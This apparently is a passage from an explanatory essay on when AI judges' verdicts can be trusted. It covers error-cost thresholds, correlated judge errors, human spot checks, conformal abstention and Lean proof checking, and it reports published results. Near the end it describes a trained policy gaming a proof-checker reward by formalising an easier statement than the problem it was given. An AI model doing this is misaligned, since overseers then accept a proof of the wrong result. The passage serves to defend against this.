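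For the mathematician, declining means doing the check herself. If an error is 50 times as bad as having to do a check, c is 0.02, and she should rely only on answers that are more than 98% likely to be right. If an error is 500 times as bad, the threshold is 99.8%.

She only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, but even that can be uncertain. With 8 false acceptances among 400 wrong solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.7%. When an error costs 500, she should check at either end of this range. When it costs 50, the right choice depends on the true figure, but a wrong choice would do little harm. At 2.7%, relying on the judge would cost her 1.3 on average, compared with 1 for a check.

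An estimate of the harm from a judge's error has to include the error's later effects. When a judge's scores are used as rewards, accepting a wrong answer also makes similar wrong answers more common. A developer who counts only the one bad answer will check the judge too little.

### Asking a second judge

A second AI judge is a cheap check. Suppose two judges each accept 2% of wrong answers, and the mathematician relies only on answers that both accept. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of wrong answers. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share is

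0.02² + ρ × 0.02 × 0.98.

If two judges are each wrong in 2% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 1% of cases, some 25 times the rate if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 1, both are wrong in 2% of cases, so the second judge adds nothing.

Pritchard recommends looking for independent support, but Titelbaum observes that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what makes a check independent. For judges, the correlation between their errors is a reasonable measure of independence. Yang and colleagues estimated this correlation for juries made up of repeated votes by a single model, with enough randomness in its output for the votes to differ. On their set of 419 difficult comparisons, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models.

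Extra votes therefore made little difference. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 when they used the measured correlation.

These correlations are between repeated votes by one model and cover all errors, so they may not hold for false acceptances by two different judges. If they did hold for the two judges above, 1.4% of wrong answers would get past both at a correlation of 0.7, and 1.9% at 0.95. Two different models may do better, but Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also fell short of what independent errors would achieve, possibly in part because all the models received the same prompt.

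Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate. Debating with the stronger GLM-5.1 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 24 percentage points, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 reached 90.0% on its own, so the pair did no better than its stronger member. The software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer and kept no record of how often this happened, so some of the gain may not come from the debate.

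The mathematician can measure how correlated the judges' mistakes are by giving both judges the same wrong answers. If each independently accepts 2% of 400 wrong answers, they will both accept the same one 0.16 times on average. Two or three shared mistakes would therefore suggest that their mistakes are correlated.

A second judge can be useful even if its errors are correlated with the first judge's. If the correlation is 0.5 for right and wrong solutions alike, and both judges have the error rates in the running example, 0.7% of the solutions that both accept are wrong, compared with 1.4% when the mathematician relies on the first judge alone. The break-even cost of an error rises from 72 to 137. But the second judge rejects about 14 of the 570 right solutions that the first accepted.

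### Spot checks and corrected totals

Human spot checks are the simplest way to measure how well a judge works on its current cases. If the mathematician checks a random sample of the answers her judge has accepted, she can directly estimate the share that are wrong, which she needs for the cost rule. If she found no errors in about 150 checks, she could be 95% confident that this share is below 2%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.2%, she would need about 1,500 checks without an error. So when an error costs 500, checking every answer she uses is easier, unless she plans to use many more than 1,500.

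The sample has to be random, because someone who checks only the answers that look odd will miss wrong answers that look normal. Sampling also has to continue if the source of the answers changes, as it does while a policy is in training. A developer can supplement random checks with a search for the patterns that had the highest exposure before training. These checks don't catch errors that people can't recognise.

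Someone who needs only a total, such as the share of right answers on a benchmark, can use the earlier formula for the share of right solutions to correct the judge's count for its known error rates. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also provides a margin of error that allows for chance in both the answers judged and the human-labelled sample used to measure the error rates. In a test on six chatbots from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, the method's 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

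The researchers also compared this method with using the human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, the labels alone would have given more precise results for all seven judges tested. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. But for the judge in the running example, when 60% of the solutions are right, using human labels to correct its verdicts gives about the same precision as using nearly six times as many labels alone.

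The correction still fails if the judge's error rates on the answers being counted differ from the rates used in the formula. The formula divides by J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so even a slight difference has a large effect when J is small. Fiedler simulated a comparison between two models whose true scores differed by 5 percentage points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates gave worse results than using the judge's uncorrected verdicts. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J for each model before using a shared correction. The mathematician also can't learn from a corrected total which of her solutions are wrong.

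### Letting the judge abstain

For that, she needs some sign of which individual answers are doubtful. Suppose the judge marks 58 of its 578 acceptances as doubtful, including 6 of the 8 wrong ones. The table shows the total cost of three policies if each check costs 1.

| | Error costs 50 | Error costs 100 | Error costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 400 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Check the 58 doubtful answers | 158 | 258 | 1,058 |
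| Check all 578 | 578 | 578 | 578 |

Checking only the answers the judge marked as doubtful is best when an error costs 50 or 100. When an error costs 500, she should check everything, because the two wrong answers the judge did not mark would cost more than checking the rest. The saving depends on the judge marking wrong answers more often than chance would. If it had marked 58 answers at random, they would have included fewer than one of the wrong ones on average.

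Conformal prediction is a way to attach a guarantee to such signs of doubt. Gupta and Kumar used it with judges that score summaries from 1 to 5:

1. Collect summaries that both people and the judge have scored, and calculate how far apart the two scores are for each.
2. Choose a distance that covers slightly more than 90% of these gaps. With 99 summaries, this is the 90th smallest gap.
3. For a new summary, report every score within that distance of the judge's score.

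If the distance is 1 and the judge gives a new summary a 4, the method gives a range of 3 to 5. If the new summary comes from the same source as the earlier ones, this range will contain the human score at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the judge is, because a worse judge gets wider ranges. Gupta and Kumar suggest relying on the judge when the range contains one or two scores and considering a human check when it contains all five.

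Gupta and Kumar tested four judges on four qualities, and the ranges contained the human score at the promised 90% rate in all 16 combinations. But the ranges were often too wide to be useful. The average range contained about 3 of the 5 possible scores for relevance and 3.9 for coherence, but about 4.9 for fluency and for consistency with the source. A range of 1 to 5 always contains the human score, so it is uninformative. The judges, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, were fairly small or old, so newer ones might produce narrower ranges.

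Gupta and Kumar also report a correlation of 0.58 between the width of the range and the size of the error across all the data. Within a single quality, however, the correlation was at most 0.34, and for relevance it was about zero. The width therefore mostly reflected which quality the judge was scoring, and was much less useful for identifying the summaries it had scored badly.

This is partly because, once the distance is fixed, the width of the range depends only on the judge's score. With a distance of 2, a score of 3 gives the full range from 1 to 5, while a score of 5 gives only 3 to 5. A judge that confidently gave a terrible summary a 5 would get one of the narrowest ranges. A version that used a better measure of the judge's doubt about each summary could avoid this.

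The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If a fifth of the summaries are difficult, and the ranges contain the human score for every easy summary but only half of the difficult ones, they still contain it 90% of the time overall. The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ from the old ones, as they will if a developer trains a policy to get high scores from the judge.

### Proof checkers

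Mathematics has a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules. The proof's layout and its author's reputation make no difference. If the student's proof about n² + n were in Lean, the kernel would reject the line n² + n = n(n − 1).

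As long as the kernel has no bugs, its acceptance of a proof meets both of the philosophers' conditions. The proof could not easily have been invalid, and if it had been, the kernel would have rejected it. This remains true when an AI system makes millions of attempts, or when a developer trains it on the kernel's verdicts, because the kernel never accepts an invalid proof.

Most mathematicians still write their proofs in ordinary prose, which Lean's kernel can't check. Someone who wants to rely on such a proof has to read it, trust a person or an AI judge that has read it, or translate it into Lean.

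Even a perfect kernel leaves room for luck, because it checks only that the code proves the formal statement. It can't check that this statement means what the mathematician thinks it means. Suppose she wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisor larger than itself. Every positive whole number fits that definition, so the formal statement is trivially true, since any even number is 1 plus another positive whole number. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the mathematician now has a true belief and a valid proof, but the proof is of a different statement, so her belief is true by luck, like that of the man who reads the stopped clock.

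Real mismatches can be much harder to spot. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula with a subtraction may not mean what it does on paper. A theorem may also include an assumption that nothing could satisfy, in which case it is true but applies to nothing. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms or fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder, so readers have to check that the proof depends only on the standard axioms.

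Training can make such mismatches more likely. If a policy writes both the formal statement and the proof, and receives a reward whenever the kernel accepts the proof, it can earn the reward by stating and proving something easier than the problem it was given. The procedure therefore has a blind spot even though the kernel does not. An AI judge could compare the formal statement with the original problem, but that judge might have blind spots too.

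The mathematician still has far less to check than before, because a proof may run to thousands of lines while the statement and the definitions specific to it may take up only a page. She can also test the definitions on simple cases. If she asks whether 4 counts as a prime, she will find the mistake in the Goldbach code at once. Better still, she can write the formal statement herself before the AI system starts work and not let the system change it, so that it can't replace her problem with an easier one.
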